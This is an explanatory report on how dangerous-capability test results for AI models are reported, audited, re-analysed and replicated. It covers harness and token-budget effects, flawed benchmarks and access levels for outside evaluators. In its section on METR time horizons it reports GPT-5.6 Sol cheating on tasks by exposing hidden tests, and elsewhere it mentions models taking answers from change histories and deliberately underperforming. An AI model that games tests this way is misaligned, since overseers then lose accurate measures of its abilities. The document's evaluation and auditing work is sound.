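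Both scores are correct. The Standard harness is for comparing models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter shows what one model can do with the tools its maker built for it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) draws the same distinction, recommending a fixed set-up for comparing systems and the strongest credible set-up for finding out what a system can do. A danger test is meant to find out what a system can do, so the higher score would be the one to worry about. If ARC-AGI-3 were a danger test with a threshold of 80%, a developer could truthfully report that Astra was below it by citing the lower score.

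Within days, many readers were repeating a faulty comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The technology news site The Next Web explained this in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, after making the same mistake in its own launch coverage. The opening of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% without naming the harness.

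The same thing happens in tests of hacking. Righetti recounts that several months after the release of GPT-4 Turbo, a Google security team connected it to specialised debugging tools, and its scores on a set of attack tasks rose from roughly 5–25% to 75–100%. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised a model's budget in tests on simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), performance also improved, by up to 59%, and was still improving at 100 million. OpenAI says that evaluators should describe such a score as the model's performance with that harness (the software and tools connected to the model) and budget, not as the limit of what the model can do.

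Testers can look for such effects before they settle on a set-up. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, lists elicitation experiments as a step in running an automated test. A developer that has run these experiments can publish how the score changed between set-ups. If a developer reports only one set-up, readers can't see how the model would have scored under the many others it could have chosen.

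### Two critics and the system cards they read

Righetti and Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website on AI companies' safety claims, checked companies' conclusions against their own published reports. The models they wrote about are long out of date, but their criticisms show how much a careful reader can check without raw data.

Righetti examined o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI concluded that the model could help experts plan a biological attack but couldn't meaningfully help novices, who would need coaching in hands-on laboratory work. If OpenAI had found that the model could help novices, it would have had to add safeguards before release. OpenAI was developing a real laboratory test but released the model before finishing it, and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead.

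On ProtocolQA, which asks about errors in laboratory instructions, the final model scored 81%. The system card didn't include a human score, but the test's designers had published one of about 79% for experts with access to Google. Righetti thought this test was probably easier than coaching a novice, so a clear failure would have been reassuring, but the model didn't fail.

The card gave a near-final version's score on a test of tacit knowledge, 69.1%, but didn't include an expert score or an example question, so Righetti couldn't tell whether the model had failed or had matched the experts.

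Only the DNA cloning test showed a clear gap between the model and experts. The model scored 39.4%, about halfway between guessing (20%) and experts (60%). But the questions may be harder than anything some attackers would face, and the experts had specialised software that the model lacked. Righetti reported, though, that when the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview such tools, its cloning score did not clearly change.

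So one of the three tests gave some support to OpenAI's conclusion, and even that support was debatable. Righetti said he couldn't tell whether the model was dangerous, and doubted whether OpenAI could. He also credited OpenAI with publishing enough to let him check, which other companies had not done.

He also complained that most of the scores came from a version that was still in training. The full o1 model had the same problem, because OpenAI had run its danger tests on an earlier version that followed instructions less well. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes an informal defence by an OpenAI employee who posts as "Roon", who said that the tests are there to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to measure its ability strictly. This defence doesn't work, because a weaker version can fail at a dangerous task that the released one could do.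 A tester who wants to certify safety therefore has more reason to use a version at least as capable as the one on sale. By January 2025, OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* did at least say that its results were for the launched version unless it noted otherwise.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, complained more broadly that companies published strong scores and then declared their models safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. OpenAI had concluded that o3 did not reach its "High" level for biology. Yet OpenAI said o3's score on one of the four biology tests was close to the test's ceiling, and o3 matched or beat the experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't say why these scores fell short of High, or what scores would have reached it.

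OpenAI may have had a good reason for its verdict, since a written test can't show whether a beginner could carry out the work with a model's help. One reader who replied to Stein-Perlman defended very high thresholds on similar grounds, arguing that current tests make models look more useful than they are because they don't require long memory or learning on the job. But OpenAI had to make that argument itself if it wanted readers to accept its verdict. OpenAI concedes in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, but this general caveat doesn't supply the reasoning missing from the o3 report.

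Stein-Perlman criticized Anthropic's elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's results. Anthropic had noted that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though he allowed that it might have had a good reason. Outsiders could not settle the question from the report.

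Stein-Perlman also found that Google DeepMind had changed its method. It first gave its model one attempt at a research task and reported a score of about 0.15, then recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. The worst case was Meta, which had taken low scores on some hacking tests as evidence that its model was far from dangerous. When other researchers gave the model better elicitation, one score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman adds that the model wasn't in fact dangerous, so Meta had reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. He calls his examples cherry-picked, so they show how large the error can be but not its usual size.

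Later reports have fixed some of this. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives the numerical thresholds for biology tests that the o3 card lacked. But OpenAI still combined the results by judgement, so a reader can't work out which scores would have led it to a different conclusion. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to report the claim they are testing, the system, the budget, the elicitation methods and their checks for invalid results. Four months later, according to TNW, the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy checked the Astra card for details of OpenAI's internal test of how often the model makes things up, and didn't find even the number of questions.

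### A tight token limit in the invented test

Suppose the invented developer now publishes its method. It ran the 40 tasks on the release version with refusal training removed, gave the model a command line, and counted an attempt as successful if the model retrieved a hidden string of text. It stopped each attempt after 100,000 tokens.

A specialist will notice the last number, because if comparable tasks usually take a model several hundred thousand tokens, some of the 130 failures may have been attempts that ran out of tokens. She then has good reason to think that 35% is too low and to move her estimate of m towards 0.55.

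But she can't say what the score should have been. To reach the 50% threshold, the model would have had to succeed on 30 more attempts, which is 23% of those it failed. If only 20 attempts hit the limit, a higher limit could have raised the score to 45% at most, and the verdict wouldn't change. If 120 hit it, the score could have been far above 50%. The description doesn't include this number, but the developer could add it in one sentence without helping an attacker much.

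The AISI's results show that budgets matter, but they can't be used to correct the 35% figure. The AISI's largest improvement was 59%, which would raise 35% to about 56%, over the threshold. However, that improvement was the top of a range, came from other tasks, and started from a budget already 100 times larger than the invented one.

### When the description is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the developer ran the test as described, and readers can't confirm that from the description. The invented developer might have made eight attempts at each task and kept the five worst, and its account of "five attempts each" would look normal. Readers can't detect honest mistakes this way either. If one of the model's tools crashed in every third attempt and nobody noticed, the method section would still list the tool.

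Evaluators can publish a clear scoring rule and still apply it incorrectly. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the model at first seemed able to handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that it had received credit for some of them by exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A reader who had only METR's description of the tasks and scoring could not have told which estimate was right.

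STREAM can't close this gap, and McCaslin and colleagues don't claim that it does. It grades how a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could get full marks for fully describing a useless test. McCaslin and colleagues also acknowledge that a detailed report doesn't guarantee that outsiders can repeat the test.

An employee, an appointed evaluator or someone with a leaked log could at least contradict a statement as specific as "five attempts each, 100,000 tokens, release version" if it were false. An outsider who wants to check the statement herself needs the record of the attempts.

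## Per-task scores and transcripts, and recomputing the result

If the hypothetical developer publishes the score for every attempt, a specialist can recalculate the overall result. She finds that the model solved ten of the 40 tasks in all five attempts, solved 20 in only one of the five, and never solved the other ten. That makes 70 successes in 200 attempts, which matches the 35% the developer reported. She can also calculate several figures that the developer didn't report, some of which make its conclusion look less certain.

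### What the marks add to the average

The model solved 30 of the 40 tasks (75%) at least once. A reader who knew only the average couldn't have worked that out. If they had assumed that every task had the same 35% chance of success, they would have estimated that the model solved about 88% of the tasks (1 − 0.65⁵) at least once in five attempts.

The marks also give the share for an attacker who has time for only two or three tries. If the model made n attempts at a task and succeeded in c of them, then

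share solved within k tries = average over all tasks of (1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k))

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula gives the chance that k attempts, picked at random from those on record, include at least one success. For a task that the model solved once in five attempts, the chance with two tries is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. Over all 40 tasks, the share rises from 35% with one try to 45% with two, 55% with three, 65% with four and 75% with five. The developer set its threshold for the average, so 55% with three tries doesn't breach it. But a reader who worries about patient attackers might ask why the developer chose the average.

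The specialist can also calculate how much the 35% might owe to chance. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of a result. The earlier interval of 28% to 42% treats all 200 attempts as independent, with a standard error of

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 200) = 0.034

To allow for the fact that attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike, she takes the success rate on each task, pᵢ, and measures how widely the 40 rates scatter around their average, p:

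√(Σ(pᵢ − p)² / (40 × 39)) = √(5.9 / 1,560) = 0.061

The interval now runs from about 23% to 47%. This is the right interval for a claim about hacking tasks of this kind, of which these 40 are a sample. Almost all readers care about that broader claim. For a claim about only these 40 tasks, the interval would be narrower, about 31% to 39%, because half of them gave the same result every time.

Real attempts at the same task also tend to succeed or fail together. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied the software tasks that METR uses to compare models. METR usually has a model try each task several times, and in 83% of cases the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

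METR's tasks also come in families of up to 20 similar ones, and a model may do well or badly on a whole family. In a March note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) explains that it calculates its intervals by redrawing families, then tasks, then attempts at random, and recomputing the result each time. If the 40 invented tasks also came in families, the interval of 23% to 47% would probably still be too narrow. An outsider could check this only if the developer published the groupings along with the marks.

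### Broken tasks

The specialist can't tell from a mark of "fail" why the model failed. When she reads the transcripts, she finds that five of the ten tasks the model never solved were impossible, because the machine it was supposed to break into never started. She drops the 25 attempts at those tasks, and the average becomes 70 out of 175, or 40%. The share of tasks solved at least once becomes 30 out of 35, or 86%. With fewer tasks left, the grouped interval widens to about 27% to 53%. The average is still below the 50% threshold, but the interval now includes it, so the developer can no longer rule out by statistics alone that the model would reach the threshold on tasks like these.

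If the auditor looks for faults only in the tasks the model failed, her corrections can only raise its score. The ten tasks it solved every time might be faulty too, for instance if the grader accepts an empty answer. A fair audit uses the same rule for every task, and ideally the auditor decides whether a task is broken before learning how the model did on it.

Some of the best-known public tests have turned out to contain many broken tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that companies have widely used to show how well their models write code. Each problem gives the model a real bug report, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. Experts had already screened the set in 2024 to remove unfair problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did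 not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of them had serious faults.

In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the hidden tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. One test imported a function called get_annotation, so any solution that gave the function another name failed, even if it worked. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the description. One problem described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that fixed three faults.

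By these figures, about 82 of the 500 problems were broken. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months. Progress may have been slow because few fair problems were left to solve, but a reader who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that models were reaching the limits of their ability.

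OpenAI's per-task results also showed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option called edit_only that the problem didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced an option with that name. OpenAI could use the per-task results to choose which transcripts to check, and this one suggested that the model had seen the answer in training.

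OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of that test's 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the grading tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated those tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken. Engineers who reviewed the same 286 tasks found 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The engineers formed a view of each task from the problem, its tests and a reference solution before they saw the transcripts or the automated analysis. This made them somewhat less likely to explain away a model's failures.

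Faults in this test had clearly raised some scores. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, the minimum is 56. Some tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, and the engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the whole set. Some models also cheated by taking answers from the projects' change histories, which led the company Artificial Analysis to stop using the test in its rankings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

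Anyone can audit a test whose problems are public. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, is almost entirely private, so outsiders had to wait for Epoch to find its errors. On May 11, 2026, Epoch reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Only 12 of the remaining 338 are public.

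*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a post on Backlist, which reposts news about AI, reports that all scores rose and the order of the models stayed much the same. That is reassuring for readers who use the test to compare models. It would be less reassuring for a test of dangerous capabilities, where the verdict depends on whether a score crosses a fixed threshold, because every model's score can be too low without any change in their order.

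### One set of attempts, three time horizons

Transcripts can also leave room for disagreement about a success. METR's headline measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person needs. To estimate the horizon, it fits a curve to the marks:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

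In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In some attempts, Sol's interim submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another task, Sol extracted source code that described the expected answer.

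METR published three results.

| What METR did with the cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Marked them as failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Marked them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

None of these rules is obviously right. Marking a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Marking it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out only works if the model cheats about as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. Doing so also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

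The same choice would matter much less in the invented test. Suppose the model turns out to have cheated on two of the ten tasks it always solved. With the broken tasks already removed, the average is 40% if those ten attempts count as successes, 34% if they count as failures, and 36% if the specialist drops the two tasks. METR's estimates differ more than twentyfold because they come from a curve. None of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so there is little data to constrain the far end of the curve, and changing a few scores on long tasks can move it a long way.

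METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based that on scores OpenAI had shared with it and on the long-term trend. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, it would have followed its stated method exactly, and readers wouldn't have known how much the result depended on one rule. With all three numbers, they can see that dependence, but they would need the transcripts to judge whether METR had labelled the attempts correctly.

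### What outsiders did with METR's files

METR publishes its analysis code and raw data alongside its running chart of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The files include whether each attempt succeeded and how long a person needs for the task. Investors, politicians and campaigners have cited the chart, so many people have had a reason to test it.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's curve assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both have improved tenfold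 on METR's chart. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's did. They didn't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

Recomputing results has also narrowed other people's objections. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 of the tasks in METR's original data take a person between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a published horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. It had failed every task between two and four hours, but there were only about six of these, mostly hacking contests. The writer also suspected that the exponential trend came from METR's choice of curve. In the replies, a METR employee fitted a different kind of curve and still got an exponential trend, and another reader got a similar trend, with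 somewhat wider intervals, without assuming any curve shape. The writer accepted that the choice of curve probably didn't matter. The complaint about the 14 tasks was sound, and METR agrees that its choice of tasks is its largest source of uncertainty.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* raises the possibility that models had seen the tasks in training. Its author traced 35 families of tasks in METR's public repository and found 21 in which the problems or their solutions were public. METR later tested how much this mattered in its newer, larger set, about 15% of which is public. When it dropped the public tasks, most time horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because of a handful of AI research tasks. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them. METR suspects that the model is good at that kind of work, but scores alone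 can't show whether skill or prior exposure to the tasks explains the drop.

METR found a mistake in its own fitting procedure, and correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. As an experiment, it also rescored Opus 4.6 as succeeding on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its scores had improved. The original curve was shallow because the model occasionally failed very easy tasks. Without those failures, a steeper curve fitted better and reached 50% success at a shorter task length. Nobody could discover this effect from the published horizon.

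Repeated attempts also let researchers study questions that can't be answered from an average. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that a model has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work in a task. He later concluded instead that the risk falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates alone can't support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same success rates. Measuring how often two attempts at the same task both succeed helps distinguish the two explanations, because if tasks differ greatly in difficulty, a model that solves one once will usually solve it again.

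For the five leading models in METR's older data, Zhao's results are evidence against a falling risk. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also lists several assumptions that can't be verified from the data, including that attempts at the same task don't influence one another. Someone with METR's computer records could check some of them.

Even people who agree on the method can't settle every question with the data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the same scores. All four fit the past equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

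### Proposals to make item-level release normal

Most AI researchers don't publish results in this detail. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, cite a 2018 analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their evaluation results. They want researchers to release every recorded result for every item, including full or partial transcripts, along with the items and their labels.

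Their main argument is that an average can hide a dangerous pattern. One system that classified faces as male or female was right 90% of the time, but it was wrong about 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Another system was better overall than six radiologists at detecting breast cancer but missed some cancers that all six had found. Similarly, a model that averages 35% on hacking tasks might succeed nearly 100% of the time against the kind of system that hospitals use, and a specialist could discover that only if she could see the model's score on each task.

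They also warn that anyone who divides data into enough small groups will find a striking difference somewhere by chance. With 40 tasks, the specialist could easily find five that share a feature and have an alarming success rate. She should decide which features matter before she looks at the results.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing item-level data in a common format by default. It introduces an archive called OpenEval, which has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items. With so many models, the researchers could check whether each item separates strong models from weak ones by calculating the correlation between models' scores on that item and their scores on all the others. On a popular knowledge test, the correlation was 0.84 for one question but close to zero or negative for others. A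 negative correlation means that models that did well on the rest of the test tended to do worse on that question, which can be a sign of a wrong answer key.

They also examined 1,000 puzzles meant to test simple deduction, such as working out which animal Emily is afraid of if she is a wolf and wolves fear mice. The puzzles fell into three groups according to how models performed on them, and the groups matched the answers almost perfectly. One group contained nearly all the puzzles whose answer was "wolf", and another contained all those whose answer was "sheep". Models may have succeeded partly by favouring certain animals, and the average score did not show this.

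An outsider couldn't use these methods on the invented test, because they compare many models and the developer has published results for only one. She could use them if several developers ran the same 40 tasks and released their marks. A common format would save her a lot of tedious conversion work. Every Eval Ever proposes one that describes the model, the settings and the overall score. Developers can also attach a separate file with the result for each item, but the format doesn't require them to.

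Burnell and colleagues say researchers don't release results partly because cleaning and documenting files earns little credit, and partly because others might use the files to find flaws or publish first. The position paper argues, however, that generating the responses is the expensive part, and the developer has already paid for that by the time the test ends. It also suggests limiting leaks of test questions by delaying release or giving access only to approved researchers. Neither publication discusses transcripts that would teach a reader to break into a network. But the scores alone reveal very little, and the specialist needed only those to calculate the intervals and the 75%.

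### How often re-analysis changes a conclusion

Medicine has more experience with re-analysis than AI does. *Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data* (Ebrahim et al., 2014) found 37 published re-analyses of clinical trial data. In 13 of them (35%), the new analysis led to a different conclusion about which patients doctors should treat. The re-analysts most often used different statistical methods or defined the outcome differently, much as METR did with Sol's cheating. Only five of the 37 re-analyses were done by teams that shared no members with the original team.

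The best-known case since then is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents, sponsored by the drug's manufacturer. The report published in 2001 called the drug effective and generally well tolerated. Le Noury and colleagues re-analysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* (2015) and concluded that the drug had worked no better than a placebo and had caused serious harm, including an increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour. They had individual patients' records as well as the summary tables, which mattered because the original team had classed some suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", a label that would alarm few readers. Someone with only the coded results could have repeated the arithmetic correctly and still missed this, just as the specialist couldn't tell from its scores that the hacking task was broken.

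The 35% figure shows that competent people with the same data can reach different conclusions fairly often, even in a field with long-established rules for running trials. It is not an estimate of how many published AI results would change on re-analysis, and there seems to be no comparable count for AI tests. People don't choose trials for re-analysis at random. They may pick the ones they already doubt, and journals may be keener to publish a reversal than a confirmation, which could make the figure too high. It could also be too low, because the original researchers took part in most of the 37 re-analyses and had little reason to overturn their own work.

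A trial usually has a written plan that names the main outcome in advance, so re-analysts can see where the published report departed from it. The invented developer has no such plan, so an outsider can't tell which of her alternative calculations it would have accepted beforehand. But an AI test may take only a few days to repeat if the model is available, while repeating a trial takes years and new patients. Re-analysis is therefore often the only check on a trial, but in AI it can be a quick way to decide which tests are worth running again.

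### Missing files, invented files and bad tests

All of these calculations assume that the files are complete and genuine. Suppose the developer made eight attempts at each task and published the worst five. If the published attempts at a task include one success, the model must have failed only four times in total, so it solved the task in four attempts out of eight. If all five published attempts succeeded, the model never failed that task. Over all 320 attempts, the model succeeded at least 160 times, or at least 50%. The true result therefore reaches the threshold, even though the 200 published marks still average exactly 35%.

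The specialist might notice gaps in the numbering or times of the attempts, but a developer that wanted to deceive her could renumber the files. If the developer had published a cryptographic commitment to the files when it ran the test, she could detect any later change to them, but she still couldn't tell whether they included every attempt.

A developer could also make up the results. Inventing two hundred scores takes a minute. Convincing transcripts take more effort because the commands and the computer's replies have to fit the task and each other, though a language model could do much of the writing. Releasing forged transcripts is still riskier than publishing only an invented average, because each transcript contains hundreds of details that somebody might disprove, and a forgery would be hard to explain as an honest mistake.

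Even complete and genuine files come from the test that the developer chose to run. The invented model had only 100,000 tokens for each attempt, and the method section left out how many attempts reached that limit. The transcripts show that 40 did, among the 105 failures that remain after the specialist removes the broken tasks. The average would stay at 40% if all 40 would have failed anyway, and rise to 110 out of 175, or 63%, if all would have succeeded with more tokens. The threshold lies between those two figures, so she can't determine from the files which side of it the model belongs on. She would need the model itself to run those tasks again with a higher limit.

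## Access to the model, and running the test again

The specialist has read all 200 transcripts and still can't tell which side of the threshold the invented model falls on, because 40 of its attempts ran out of tokens. To find out, she has to run the test again. How much she can learn depends on which version of the model she can get and what the developer lets her do with it.

### A replication, step by step

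She first gets the version of the model that the developer tested. The developer in this invented example tested the release version with its refusal training removed, so she can't use the product on sale. She then sets up the harness with the same command line, tools, instructions and limit of 100,000 tokens. She also copies the sampling settings, which control how random the model's choice of words is.

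If the developer has published the 40 tasks, she can use them as they are. If it has only described them, she has to build her own, and a different score may then mean only that her tasks are easier or harder. Five of the original tasks are impossible, and if she has the originals, she leaves those five broken for the first rerun. Fixing them would give her a better test, but she couldn't tell whether a different score came from the model or from the fixes.

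She decides in advance to make five attempts at every task, so that she can't stop when the average suits her. She scores the attempts by the developer's rule. If she thinks the rule is too lenient, she can apply a stricter one afterwards and report both results.

Few replications go this smoothly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says that a replication may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, from the exact prompts to the scoring rubric, and that these requirements are often hard to meet. Assessors usually rerun a test only when its result is surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. These reruns often reveal mistakes in the original set-up, biased scoring, or a model that reacts strongly to small changes in wording.

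The specialist's transcripts are unlikely to match the developer's word for word, even if she copies everything correctly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to commercial services that host two open models, and to their own copies of the same models. They set each model to always choose its most likely next word, which should remove the randomness, but the outputs never matched exactly. They suspect that differences in hardware and software were the cause. A replication therefore has to compare success rates, which vary by chance.

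### Two reruns of the invented test

Suppose the invented developer lets anyone download the version it tested. The specialist reruns the test at the original settings, and the model succeeds in 66 of 200 attempts, or 33%. The developer reported 35%. Chance could easily account for the two-point gap, so the rerun confirms the developer's figure.

The rerun is also evidence that the developer didn't publish only the worst five of eight attempts at each task, which outsiders couldn't check from the files. If the developer had done that, a rerun at the same settings would have scored near 50% or higher, much more than the 33% it scored.

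Next she raises the limit to one million tokens, and the model succeeds in 110 attempts, or 55%. The developer's number is still accurate, because the model scores about 35% with 100,000 tokens. But the developer's conclusion that "the model is below the threshold" is wrong when the model has enough tokens to finish.

She needs to check that the extra 20 points aren't luck. If she has only the developer's average and a margin of error for it, she has to treat the two runs as separate samples. The standard error is 6.15 points for the developer's run and 6.11 for hers, so the standard error of the difference is

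√(6.15² + 6.11²) = 8.7 points

The gap is 2.3 times that, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 37 points. More tokens probably helped, but she can't tell whether they helped a little or a lot.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Another 40 hacking tasks might have been easier or harder, and the 8.7 points allow for that separately in each run. But both runs used the same 40 tasks, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. With the developer's per-task scores, she can subtract the old success rate from the new one on each task and see how widely the differences scatter. Say that 13 tasks gained three successes each, one gained a single success, and the other 26 didn't change. If dᵢ is the difference on task i and d is the average difference, the standard error is

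√(Σ(dᵢ − d)² / (40 × 39)) = √(3.12 / 1,560) = 0.045

or 4.5 points. The interval for the gap shrinks to between 11 and 29 points, without a single extra attempt.

Pairing also makes the 33% a much stronger confirmation. If the model lost one success on eight tasks and gained one on four, the standard error of the two-point gap would be 1.7 points instead of 8.7. The specialist could also pair her own two runs, which would show the effect of the token limit even if the developer had published only its average. She would still need the developer's per-task scores to check its run this closely.

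More tokens helped, but that doesn't quite show that the model is over the threshold. On all 40 tasks, the interval around 55% runs from about 43% to 67%, which includes 50%. Without the five broken tasks, the model succeeds in 110 of 175 attempts, or 63%, and the interval runs from about 51% to 74%. The developer could still object, perhaps fairly, that no real attacker would spend a million tokens on one target, but the published sentence didn't mention a budget.

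### What each kind of access can test

The specialist could do all this because she had the tested version on her own machines. Developers usually offer less.

| Kind of access | What an outsider can do | Claims it can test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public queries | Send prompts to the product on sale | How the product behaves today, including what it refuses | A failure may be a refusal, and the model may change |
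| A fixed version | Query one unchanging version for months | Whether a score repeats on that version | It still refuses |
| A version without safeguards | Set dangerous tasks and get a real attempt | Whether the model lacks a dangerous ability | The result depends on the outsider's elicitation |
| Permission to fine-tune | Train the model further on chosen examples | Whether a little training brings out a hidden ability | The model stays on the developer's servers, under its rules |
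| Downloadable weights | Run, alter and inspect a private copy | All of the above, at any later date | The developer may have tested a different version |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Publishing them gives outsiders the fullest access, and the developer can't withdraw or change downloaded copies. But it also gives criminals the same access as specialists, and lets anyone train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

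Developers of closed models also worry that thieves could get that access. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), part of a US government report, quotes the research group ARC, which argued that auditors need enough access to simulate what a malicious actor could do with a stolen model. Someone who can only query the finished product therefore can't check a claim that the model would be harmless even if stolen.

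Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that a model has but doesn't show, whether because of its safety training or because it is underperforming on purpose. An outsider trains the model on examples of the task and tests it again. If the score jumps after very little training, the model probably had the ability already. If it doesn't, that is better evidence that the model lacks the ability than a low score from prompting alone, though a more skilful trainer might still have succeeded.

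In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) give a more formal scheme with three Access Levels. They consider separately how deeply evaluators can examine the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black-box": prompts and outputs, including the model's written reasoning, versions saved during training, versions without refusal training, and filters that can be switched off | Minimal, such as the system prompt and the developer's assertions about its own test results | At least 20 business days |
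| AL2 | "Grey-box": also fine-tuning, control over sampling, and the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial, such as a detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | "White-box": also the model's internal activity, and training it towards any objective | Comprehensive, including full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

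None of the three parts can replace another. An evaluator who can inspect a model's internal activity may not have time to do so in a few days, and one who has read every internal report still can't find a hidden backdoor from them alone. Time is often the scarcest of the three. Apollo, a testing organisation, and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model as of January 2026.

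The levels describe what a developer gives an appointed evaluator before release. An outsider with a paid account has less access than AL1 provides, since AL1 includes a version without refusal training. An outsider with downloadable weights can do everything to the model that AL3 allows, for as long as she likes, but she may know less about how the developer tested it than an AL1 evaluator does. If her score differs from the developer's, she may not know why.

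### Why the product on sale rarely settles a danger claim

Most outsiders have only public access, which lets them prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. If the public model breaks into a test network, it has the ability, even if the developer reported otherwise in the system card. If it fails, it may have refused the task or performed below its ability without any indication. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on customer requests may stop an outsider from making enough attempts for a statistically meaningful result.

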